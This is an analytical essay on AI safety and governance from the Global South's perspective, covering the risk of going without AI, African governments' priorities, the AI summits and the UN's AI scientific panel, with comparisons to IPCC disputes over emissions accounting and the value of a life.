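China's offers of help with AI appeal to governments that fear being left behind. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, quotes Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." For Abiy, falling behind is itself a danger, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report has no section on it.

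The Global South is a loose name for developing countries, most of which use frontier AI but don't build it. In a country with too few doctors, teachers or power stations, the choice may be between an AI service and no service.

### The risk of going without AI

The argument that a lack of AI is itself a risk starts from that choice:

1. A choice about AI is risky if it might leave people worse off than another choice open to them.
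2. Going without AI is one of the choices, and in a country short of basic services it might leave people much worse off.
3. A list that counts only the harms AI causes treats its absence as harmless.
4. How much weight to give the harms of absence is a value judgment.
5. So the list has already weighed one kind of harm against the other, before anyone debates it.

If a medical program gave dangerous advice to two in every 100 sick people, using it to replace doctors who make dangerous mistakes with one patient in 100 would double the harm. In a district with no doctor, perhaps six in every 100 sick people come to serious harm because they go untreated. If the program harmed two and helped everyone else, it would cut that number by two thirds. The program's error rate alone would not show this difference.

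The risk threshold above which an AI system should be delayed is B / (B + D), where B is the harm from a needless delay and D is the harm from a disaster. If a disaster would do 90 units of harm and a needless delay 10, the threshold is 10%. If a shortage of doctors raises the harm from delay to 30, the threshold rises to 25%. Two health ministers can therefore read the same evaluation correctly and make opposite decisions if it puts the risk between 10% and 25%.

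Still, the argument's conclusion is too strong when a list of risks is not used alone. A medicine's leaflet describes its side effects and leaves out the effects of going untreated, but the prescribing doctor considers both. Bengio and colleagues likewise state that their report focuses on risks and that general-purpose AI can also bring significant benefits. The argument does apply to a government, company or summit that decides from the list alone.

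The comparison can also go against AI, which often works worst where people need it most. At a meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. The local phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", so a model might miss the emergency. If mistakes like this raised the program's error rate in the district to eight in 100, people there would be better off without it. The district also lacks the staff to catch the errors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that rich countries score much better on the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI.

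The shortage that makes AI valuable also makes it dangerous, and nobody can tell whether the benefit or the danger is greater without testing the program in the local language and setting. A minister who is concerned about the risk of going without AI therefore has a reason to ask for more testing.

AI may also be the wrong thing to spend money on. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks widespread access to electricity. That goes too far, since many Africans do have electricity, but money spent on a national AI hub can't also be spent on the electricity grid.

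Many precautions do almost no harm to poor countries. A rural clinic, for example, loses nothing if a safeguard stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Even slowing the development of frontier models might harm these countries less than their governments suppose. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. People who don't yet use the existing models would lose little in the short run if the next ones came late. A ban on downloadable models would probably hurt them more, because local developers adapt those models to local languages.

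### Three complaints

Critics in the Global South often make several complaints about AI safety at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Some in the Global South object to being left out of decisions about AI. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, while seven states belong to all of them. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) warns that AI governance may fail worldwide if countries with so much at stake have little influence over it.

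Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated experts to advise on the 2026 safety report, so the exclusion isn't total. But developing countries have had better access to general discussions than to the bodies that do the technical work. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the meeting Digital Watch recorded that his country was the only member from the Global South in the international network of AI safety institutes. He added that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", a description that would also exclude much of Europe.

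Other critics care more about which harms people study than about who attends. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI program pointed out that developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. Africa has more than 2,000, and Masakhane, a leading project on African language technology, works on about 50. Chenai Chair, who directs Masakhane's language hub, said a farming tool that speaks in a man's voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. She didn't present evidence that this has happened, but a standard accuracy test wouldn't detect it.

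Work is another neglected subject. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, notes that people in the Global South label the data and moderate the content that AI companies depend on. They may also lose jobs to the resulting AI systems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry association's figure of almost two million digital workers in Kenya and raises the concern that automation will bring outsourced work back to rich countries.

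Dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to measure, but Bengio did address it in the 2025 safety report, writing that American developers had produced 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023 and that this put poorer countries at risk of dependency. Segun and colleagues recall reports from 2020 that hackers or Chinese agencies had spied on the African Union's headquarters through its cameras. China denied it, and a customer who can't inspect the equipment has no good way to find out who is right.

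The last complaint is that countries in the Global South bear the burden of precautions that others designed. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, every bank outside the access program had to prepare for such attacks without the model, including banks in countries with no say in the decision. Rules can also be a burden, if a small firm in Lagos has to produce paperwork meant for a giant in California. This complaint has less evidence behind it than the other two. The best-documented problem is that foreign precautions may not work. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues finding that safety evaluations from elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings. They warn of "governance dependency", in which a country imports its rules as well as its models.

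Including Global South countries in negotiations on AI rules would address the first complaint, but their diplomats won't necessarily ask for tests in minority languages. Funding language research would address part of the second complaint but wouldn't change the rules.

### What African governments emphasize

Iluobe and Selvan studied how African governments weigh AI's opportunities against its dangers. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements made by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries, plus the African Union's. They rated each source by hand on measures that included how much it emphasized development and how prominent safety was, defining safety broadly to include ethics and governance.

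All 14 strategies rated high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's also rated high on safety. The strategies of Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union rated medium-high on safety, South Africa's rated medium, and those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia rated low.

Nine countries appear in both halves of the study, and their ratings suggest that governments appear more concerned about safety in their strategies than in their leaders' public remarks.

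| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Four countries rate lower in public than on paper, and only South Africa rates higher. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to be aspirational and may promise more than a government can deliver.

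The ratings are based on 35 texts from 11 sources, about three each, so one speech to investors could change a country's rating. Language barriers kept some material out. The ratings are also subjective, and the paper doesn't report whether a second reader would have given the same ones. Some details are inconsistent: the introduction mentions 12 national strategies instead of 13, and Nigeria is rated high in the table but "intermediate" in the text. The study doesn't rate European or Asian strategies in the same way, so it can't show that African governments neglect safety more than others do, and Iluobe and Selvan don't claim that they do.

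Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from structural ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, the erosion of democratic accountability and AI that pursues goals of its own. Their main criticism is that African governments discuss the proximate risks and largely ignore the structural ones. But Kenya's strategy names data colonialism and "platform power" as challenges. Iluobe and Selvan mention this while discussing proximate risks, although platform power looks like a clear case of concentrated power. Counting it as structural would weaken their finding a little, which shows that a value-laden choice of category can affect a study of other people's priorities.

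One view is that safety is a luxury good, which a government pursues only after meeting basic needs. On this view, a ministry without enough teachers is right to ignore uncertain or distant dangers. This is partly right, but it faces two objections. First, many of the dangers are already present. Doctored audio clips and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and dependence on foreign technology is growing now. Second, politics shapes the trade-off between safety and opportunity, partly because lobbying by technology companies influences which issues governments take up.

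The first objection is good, but it works best for proximate risks, which these governments already discuss. The second would need evidence that governments would choose differently without the lobbying. A simpler explanation for the silence on structural risks is that an African government acting alone can hardly affect them. Zambia can regulate a lender's algorithm, but it can't make a laboratory in San Francisco slow down. Iluobe and Selvan say much the same when they call for international coordination. The limits on what one government can do also make Kenya's isolation in the network of safety institutes more worrying.

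### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits show how the international agenda has changed. Britain hosted the first in November 2023, and the summit's declaration is remembered for warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also mentions human rights, bias and privacy, and welcomes policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But its agenda for action has only two points, identifying safety risks and making policy to deal with them, and leaves out these other subjects, including development.

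*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains the May 2024 summit's texts, which call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Ten rich countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, whose annex on cooperation in safety science set out plans for a network of institutes. A wider group of ministers, including those of India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a separate statement. In it they named two severe risks, models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, and promised work on risk thresholds. Several developing countries thus formally endorsed the most technical part of the safety agenda. The same ministers also asked for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

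France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 summit and emphasized access to AI, jobs and the environment. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain thought it did too little about national security, while the American vice president had complained about excessive European regulation.

India then hosted the first summit in the Global South, in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers access to computing and data, economic growth, science, skills, energy efficiency, social empowerment and "secure and trusted AI". It doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Its initiatives are voluntary, and the declaration mostly "takes note" of them. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it.

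Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | 6 |
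| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

Counting words is too crude a method to show that India stopped believing in the dangers. That same month, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote a foreword to the International AI Safety Report in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and highlighted its material on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A working group at the Delhi summit proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The declaration's vagueness may simply have been necessary to get the United States, China and Russia to endorse one text.

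Human rights, bias and privacy are also missing, which is more surprising because critics had accused the safety agenda of neglecting these everyday harms. New Delhi replaced a list of harms with a list of opportunities, rather than replacing distant dangers with local ones.

Many observers in developing countries were nonetheless pleased. The South Centre, a policy organization of developing countries, praised the summit for making their concerns central to its agenda, and wants the new UN panel to build on it. Singh and colleagues argue that the summit established development as a legitimate aim of global cooperation on AI, rather than something to take up after safety. They also credit it with getting thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, to promise to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and publish anonymized data on how people use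 their systems. The promises are voluntary, but the one on language testing addresses a harm that earlier summits had barely touched.

Other observers thought the summit mainly served industry. In a Brookings Institution essay, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) describe it as continuing the Paris summit's move away from governance and safety toward innovation and "national AI champions", the domestic companies a government wants to promote. They report that organizers excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the chief executives of big technology companies attended. The summit also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

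AI Now had warned of something similar a month before the summit. It expected themes such as democratization to appear on the agenda in a harmless form, where more people would get access to chatbots but the same people would control them. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* is more mixed. The South African think tank welcomed the broader agenda and wider participation, but found the commitments "operationally thin", with no plan to close the gaps in infrastructure and funding.

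Both sides have a point, because they judge the summit by how it handled different complaints. It did well on representation, at least for governments, did something about language testing, and did very little about labor or dependence.

### Disagreement within the Global South

No one, including India's government, speaks for the whole Global South. Some of the most detailed demands for AI safety come from African researchers.

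Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 mostly African researchers and practitioners, propose five steps for Africa:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union

One paper on AI risks in Africa warns that powerful countries' focus on the technical side of safety could cause the world to overlook economic and social harm. It still builds on the technical work, organizing its list of African risks under the headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which it calls the "gold standard". It adds local examples, from mobile money scams using deepfakes to terrorist groups using open-source models for propaganda. It also finds a lot left to do, since only 11 of the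 41 African countries in a global index showed any evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by government or anyone else.

Their proposals have some support in governments. On February 20, the day after countries gathered to adopt a declaration that doesn't mention safety, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the same summit. Singh, from the Indian government's AI program, spoke in support. The network plans tests of multilingual AI, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments that buy AI, new evaluation methods and a study of AI in health care. The buying guidance may prove the most useful, because a government that can't regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to pay for a product that fails in its languages. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety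 and Standards*, an Indian government notice about another session, likewise presents joint action as a way for developing economies to avoid remaining "rule-takers".

Other governments give priority to adopting AI. In Iluobe and Selvan's study, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia presented AI in their public statements mainly as a source of growth and said little about its dangers. The interests of developing countries also conflict. AI Now observes that India sells software platforms to other countries in the Global South, and that Rwanda and Nigeria compete with India for investment. Indian exporters might object to a rule requiring suppliers to prove that their products work in African languages, even if it helped patients in Rwanda.

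The sharpest divisions may be within countries. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that people in the Global South face exclusion sooner than replacement. They expect AI systems that decide who gets credit, insurance or a contract to favor people with formal identities and traceable transactions. A street trader who deals in cash leaves few records, so the system refuses her a loan, and without it she creates even fewer records. Wealthy people in the same city have bank accounts and foreign connections and may do very well. This is a position paper with no new data, and mobile payments could make many informal traders visible. But it describes a risk that a country's average income would hide and that wealthy officials might not notice.

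### When development becomes a shield

A government can use the word "development" the way critics accuse companies of using "technical". AI Now argues that the promise of "AI for development" resembles earlier development narratives, which hid trade-offs and left it unclear who would pay and who would profit.

AI Now's main example is India's digital public infrastructure, which includes a national identity system and an open payments system. The government promotes both as models for poor countries. AI Now says that automated welfare decisions have locked people out of benefits, with little accountability. Two American-owned services, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, now dominate payments on the supposedly public system. Figures on how many people the technology has reached leave out both problems. But that reach is also a benefit, and because AI Now doesn't weigh it against the harms,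 the example shows only that the harms exist.

India also combines the development frame with a technical one. Under its AI governance guidelines, regulators should avoid "compliance-heavy regimes" and favor "techno-legal" methods, which build rules into software. AI Now reads this as an effort to keep AI governance "depoliticised" and friendly to innovation. India justifies using few laws by the need for growth and relies on code to do some of what laws would do, which leaves citizens with fewer places to object.

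Surveillance gives some governments a more direct reason to omit harms from their accounts of AI risk. Segun and colleagues report that Uganda's police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that a government with a poor human rights record would misuse the cameras. Uganda is also one of the countries whose public statements paid the least attention to AI safety. A government that watches its opponents is unlikely to identify surveillance as a risk, though nothing shows that the cameras explain Uganda's lack of attention to safety.

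Companies can also invoke development to deflect scrutiny. A firm that sells chatbots to schools has a strong incentive to describe the sale as help for children without teachers. That description may be true, and the school can check it by measuring what the pupils learn.

That suggests a fair way to tell when development is being used to deflect scrutiny of AI. Someone who sincerely believes that people are harmed by going without AI should be able to say who those people are and what would count as helping them, and should accept measurement of both the benefits and the damage. A government that claims a diagnostic program saves lives but won't let anyone count its mistakes is treating the harms of AI as zero. It accuses the safety agenda of the reverse error, which is ignoring the harms of going without AI.

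### Who offers help, and on what terms

Capacity building means helping a country get the skills, computing power, data and institutions to develop and use AI itself. It is the most popular answer to the risk of going without AI, and nearly everyone can support it, though they mean rather different things by it.

China's 2025 action plan promises to help developing countries, where Chinese companies have been building for years. Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centers and Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa. American companies compete with them. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital program for Kenya. Segun and colleagues see both Chinese and American strategies as threats to African control over AI, "something of a digital land grab". That may understate the benefits,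 since a foreign data center still provides computing power that Kenya would otherwise lack. But the owner sets the prices and possibly decides who can see the data.

International funds promise more independence but have much less money. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, recommended a network of training centers and a global fund. It noted that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though most of those clusters aren't well suited to advanced AI. The advisers hoped to "put a floor under the AI divide" by providing shared computers, data and models to countries that can't get them otherwise. They didn't promise to close the gap, because even rich countries struggle to get enough computing power.

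At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for such a fund. The summit prompted announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment, so his request was less than 1.5% of that amount. Twenty-five countries and organizations endorsed the summit's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to AI resources but is not binding.

Bengio found in 2025 that attempts to close the divide in AI research had not succeeded, and that there was little evidence about which remedies might work.

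Capacity building also directly affects safety, because testing a model takes many of the same resources as building one. Segun and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, which are much of a safety institute's work. The UN advisers' proposed fund would pay for testing tools and for computers to train models. A country that received only the finished product would have to rely on the supplier's assurance that it was safe.

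## Can an international scientific panel keep politics out of its findings?

If an international panel of scientists can report what the evidence shows, a country that can't test an AI model itself may not have to rely on the supplier's claim that the model is safe. The United Nations set up such a panel for AI in 2025. The panel is non-prescriptive, meaning it informs policy but doesn't recommend any. Its supporters hope that governments with opposed policies will at least accept the same facts.

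Climate researchers have long worked under a similar restriction, but they still had two bitter disputes in the 1990s, both about how to do a calculation.

### Who filled the atmosphere?

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, ranked countries by how much they were adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Brazil, China and India were all in the top five. A year later, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi responded with a booklet, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They called the idea that India and China must share the blame "an excellent example of environmental colonialism".

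Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how the institute had treated natural absorption. Oceans and plants take up much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the rest builds up in the air. To say how much of the build-up a country caused, someone has to decide whose emissions nature absorbed. The institute applied the same percentage to every country, so if half of all emissions stayed in the air, it held each country responsible for half of its own. This seemingly neutral rule gives the largest share of the planet's absorption to whoever emits the most. Agarwal and Narain instead regarded absorption as a common inheritance and gave every person on Earth an equal share.

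By their figures, the United States had about 5% of the world's people and emitted carbon dioxide equal to 26% of what the planet absorbed in a year. India had about 16% of the people and emitted the equivalent of 6% of that absorption. They assumed, for simplicity, that half of all emissions stay in the air.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 26 | 6 |
| Charge if countries share absorption by emissions | 26 − 13 = 13 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
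| Charge if countries share absorption by population | 26 − 5 = 21 | 6 − 16 = −10 |

Both methods use the same emissions and the same chemistry, but they give different results for India. Under the first, India is responsible for about a quarter as much of the build-up as the United States. Under the second, it is responsible for none and has ten units to spare, which Agarwal and Narain thought such countries should be able to sell.

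The institute's method has a decent physical argument behind it. Gases mix, so the ocean is as likely to absorb a molecule from Delhi as one from Detroit, and the institute's answer is right if the question is where the leftover gas came from. But readers take a ranking of countries as a ranking of blame. Blame depends on who has used more than a fair share, and measurements can't determine what share is fair.

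Equal shares per person are a value judgment too, and a debatable one. They reward a country for having a large population, and counting only current emissions leaves out what Britain emitted in the nineteenth century. Agarwal and Narain at least argued openly about fairness. They also disputed some of the institute's data, such as its estimates of forest clearing in Brazil and of methane from rice fields. Better measurements could settle those disagreements.

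Governments began negotiating the UN climate convention in 1991, so the choice of method mattered. Diplomats who started from the institute's ranking would ask what India was going to cut, whereas the Delhi figures would lead them to ask what America owed.

### The price of a life

The second dispute took place inside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. For its 1995 report, a team of economists estimated the total damage that global warming would do. They had to assign a monetary value to human life so that they could count deaths and lost property in the same total.

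Economists usually estimate the value of a life from what people will pay for safety. The IPCC's *Working Group III* report of 2001 has a simple example. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so the "value of a statistical life" is $1 million. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be.

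Poor people can pay less, so the method gives their lives a lower value. Fred Pearce reported in *New Scientist* (*Global row over value of human life*, 1995) that the team used values from $1.5 million in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer ones. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the chapter's summary. They called for one value for everyone, preferably the higher one.

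India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had earlier written to other ministers that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". India also objected that the economists had not adjusted for purchasing power, according to the text of the complaint in a submission by the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a London pressure group. A dollar buys more in India than in America, so converting Indian losses at market exchange rates makes them look smaller.

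One of the economists, David Pearce of University College London, refused to revise the work. He called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He granted that a single value for all lives might be legitimate, but said the IPCC hadn't asked for that. He argued that averaging the values would hardly change the overall conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for using the higher value everywhere.

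He was right about the average. Suppose, for example, that climate change kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones.

| Value of a life | Total damage from deaths | Share falling on poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 billion | 37.5% |
| $240,000 everywhere (the average for these deaths) | $24 billion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $150 billion | 90% |

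Averaging doesn't change the total, but it changes who appears to suffer. In the first row, poor countries have nine-tenths of the deaths but just over a third of the damage. Using the rich countries' value everywhere makes the total more than six times as large.

The total mattered because people could compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute said the chapter put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world's output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. He said accepting those figures would have meant telling the world that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work was a blueprint for inaction and pointed out that the IPCC's rules barred his team from recommending anything. Both statements can be true, since a team can publish a damage estimate lower than the cost of prevention without recommending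 anything.

David Pearce was also right that science doesn't support valuing every life at $1.5 million, but it doesn't support the unequal values either, at least for this purpose. Economists can study what people in a poor country will pay for safety, and the figure is useful to that country's own government, which might otherwise spend so much on preventing one danger that it could not afford clean water. But using the same figure to decide how much rich countries should do about their emissions makes the estimated damage depend on what the victims could afford to pay to avoid it. An economist could instead ask how much compensation the victims would accept for bearing the risk, and would presumably get larger answers.

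The economists would not change their chapter, and IPCC rules required the summary to reflect it. The governments nevertheless approved a summary in Montreal that October, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Britain's Parliament. The chapter stayed in the report. The relevant section of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* opens by warning that the literature is controversial, and states that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives". It points out that almost none of the research had valued lives in developing countries as highly as those in developed ones, and that using the developed countries' value everywhere would raise the estimated damages several-fold. It also reports damage estimates of $5 to $125 per ton of carbon but endorses none of them.

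This summary was better than the one it replaced at showing readers which results depended on a value judgment. The delegates were acting for their governments, and India and China had plenty to gain from a larger damage estimate, but they still found a hidden assumption that the economists had not thought worth changing. The summary also states openly that the choice of discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future losses, is partly "a question of values". It gives the example of $1,000 of damage a century from now, which counts as $370 today at a rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%.

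Later IPCC authors moved toward equal values. The 2001 report describes analysts who use one average value worldwide, which one study put at about $1 million. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, multiplying each country's value by average world income and dividing by that country's own income gives the same figure everywhere. This method counts a $1 loss ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. The authors thought this assumption broadly consistent with how governments redistribute money. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 2001 report recommended this approach "in order to treat all human beings as equal", which is an explicitly moral reason.

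The 1995 dispute may have had a lasting effect. *How much is a life worth?*, a 2007 post on the blog Global Dashboard, describes a talk in which a co-chair of the IPCC's group on cutting emissions gave figures for what the cuts would cost but none for the damage they would prevent. The blogger explains this by saying that the experts all remembered the dispute. If so, some scientists had learned to avoid the subject, and governments that later wanted to compare the costs with the benefits had less information.

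### Credibility and legitimacy

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Oweke writes that an international scientific panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Credibility comes from rigorous methods and the freedom to report what governments would rather not hear. Governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs. Too much government involvement damages the panel's credibility, and too little leads governments to ignore its findings.

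The IPCC gains legitimacy by involving governments, but it gives up speed and some freedom. Governments help to choose its questions, review its drafts and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the long chapters. Ministers can hardly dismiss a summary as foreign propaganda when their own officials accepted every sentence. But officials can use the approval process to remove inconvenient charts as well as to add missing caveats. In 2014, more than 20 years after Agarwal and Narain's booklet, governments meeting in Berlin were still disputing how to group countries. They removed several figures that grouped emissions by countries' income from another IPCC summary, though the information remained in the longer report.

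The procedure is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, so a report on AI begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be due around 2029.

The UN's AI panel works very differently.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules? | All member governments together | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who approves the summary? | Governments, line by line | The panel |
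| How long does a report take? | Six to seven years | One year |

Oweke reports that countries disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the panel. The developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel guidance on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

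Each side's position suited its circumstances. Rich countries have most of the leading universities and AI companies, so even a panel free of government influence would probably draw heavily on their research. Poor countries have fewer AI researchers but many votes at the UN. Both arguments could still be sincere, and the rich countries had reason to worry, because a channel open to Kenya would also have been open to Russia. Oweke negotiated for one side, but he is fair about the risks of both.

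The sides agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research and that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unwelcome results from their own staff. Without any insiders, though, the panel might have to guess how frontier models are built, because few people outside the companies know.

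Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own staff, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat, and asked for support from across the UN system. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the secretariat now sits within that office.

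### Choosing the forty

The panel's legal basis is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 26, 2025). It calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with extra briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel is to synthesize existing research, not carry out its own. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

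The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the blocs welcomed it for different reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, stressed capacity building and warned against mistaking the bloc's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities.

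An open call then drew more than 2,600 candidates. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed them before Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. Geographical balance counted for a lot in the selection. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. By the panel's own figures, American and Chinese owners control about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, but only a tenth of the panel's members come from those two countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

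In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. They were approved 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

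United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes speeches that leave little doubt that states saw the panel as political. The American representative called it an overreach and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. She also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. China urged the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

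The panel had not yet published anything when the United States and Ukraine objected. The American objection was to the panel's existence and the way the UN had chosen its members. A ban on recommendations could not have answered either country's objection, because these were disputes about who counts as an expert, which arise when members are chosen, before a panel has any findings.

The American complaint about secrecy has some merit, since candidates went through an internal UN review. The complaint about regulation is weaker, because the panel can't regulate anything and the resolution doesn't let it recommend that others do.

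### A report without recommendations

The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, less than five months after the appointments. It sorts its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
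- management, governance and reliability

The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the panel's work as a source of evidence. The resolution gave them little room to make recommendations in any case.

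The report follows the rule if a recommendation means a sentence telling governments to do something. But its executive summary contains a good deal about what ought to happen. The panel writes that realizing AI's benefits while minimizing its risks "requires good governance", and that access for all requires dedicated investments and policies. Scientists can properly make conditional claims like these. A doctor who says that a patient must stop smoking to avoid a second heart attack is describing cause and effect, but the patient hears an instruction because almost nobody wants another heart attack.

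Value judgments also enter through definitions. The United Nations panel hopes for "good jobs", which it defines as those with fair pay, autonomy for workers and "a reliable path to social dignity". Many people would like such jobs, but no evidence shows that this definition is better than one that gives more weight to job security or the number of jobs. The evidence dilemma, over whether governments should act on weak evidence, is framed slightly in favour of acting early. The right choice depends on which mistake would be worse, a problem known as inductive risk, and the White House and the European Commission would give different answers.

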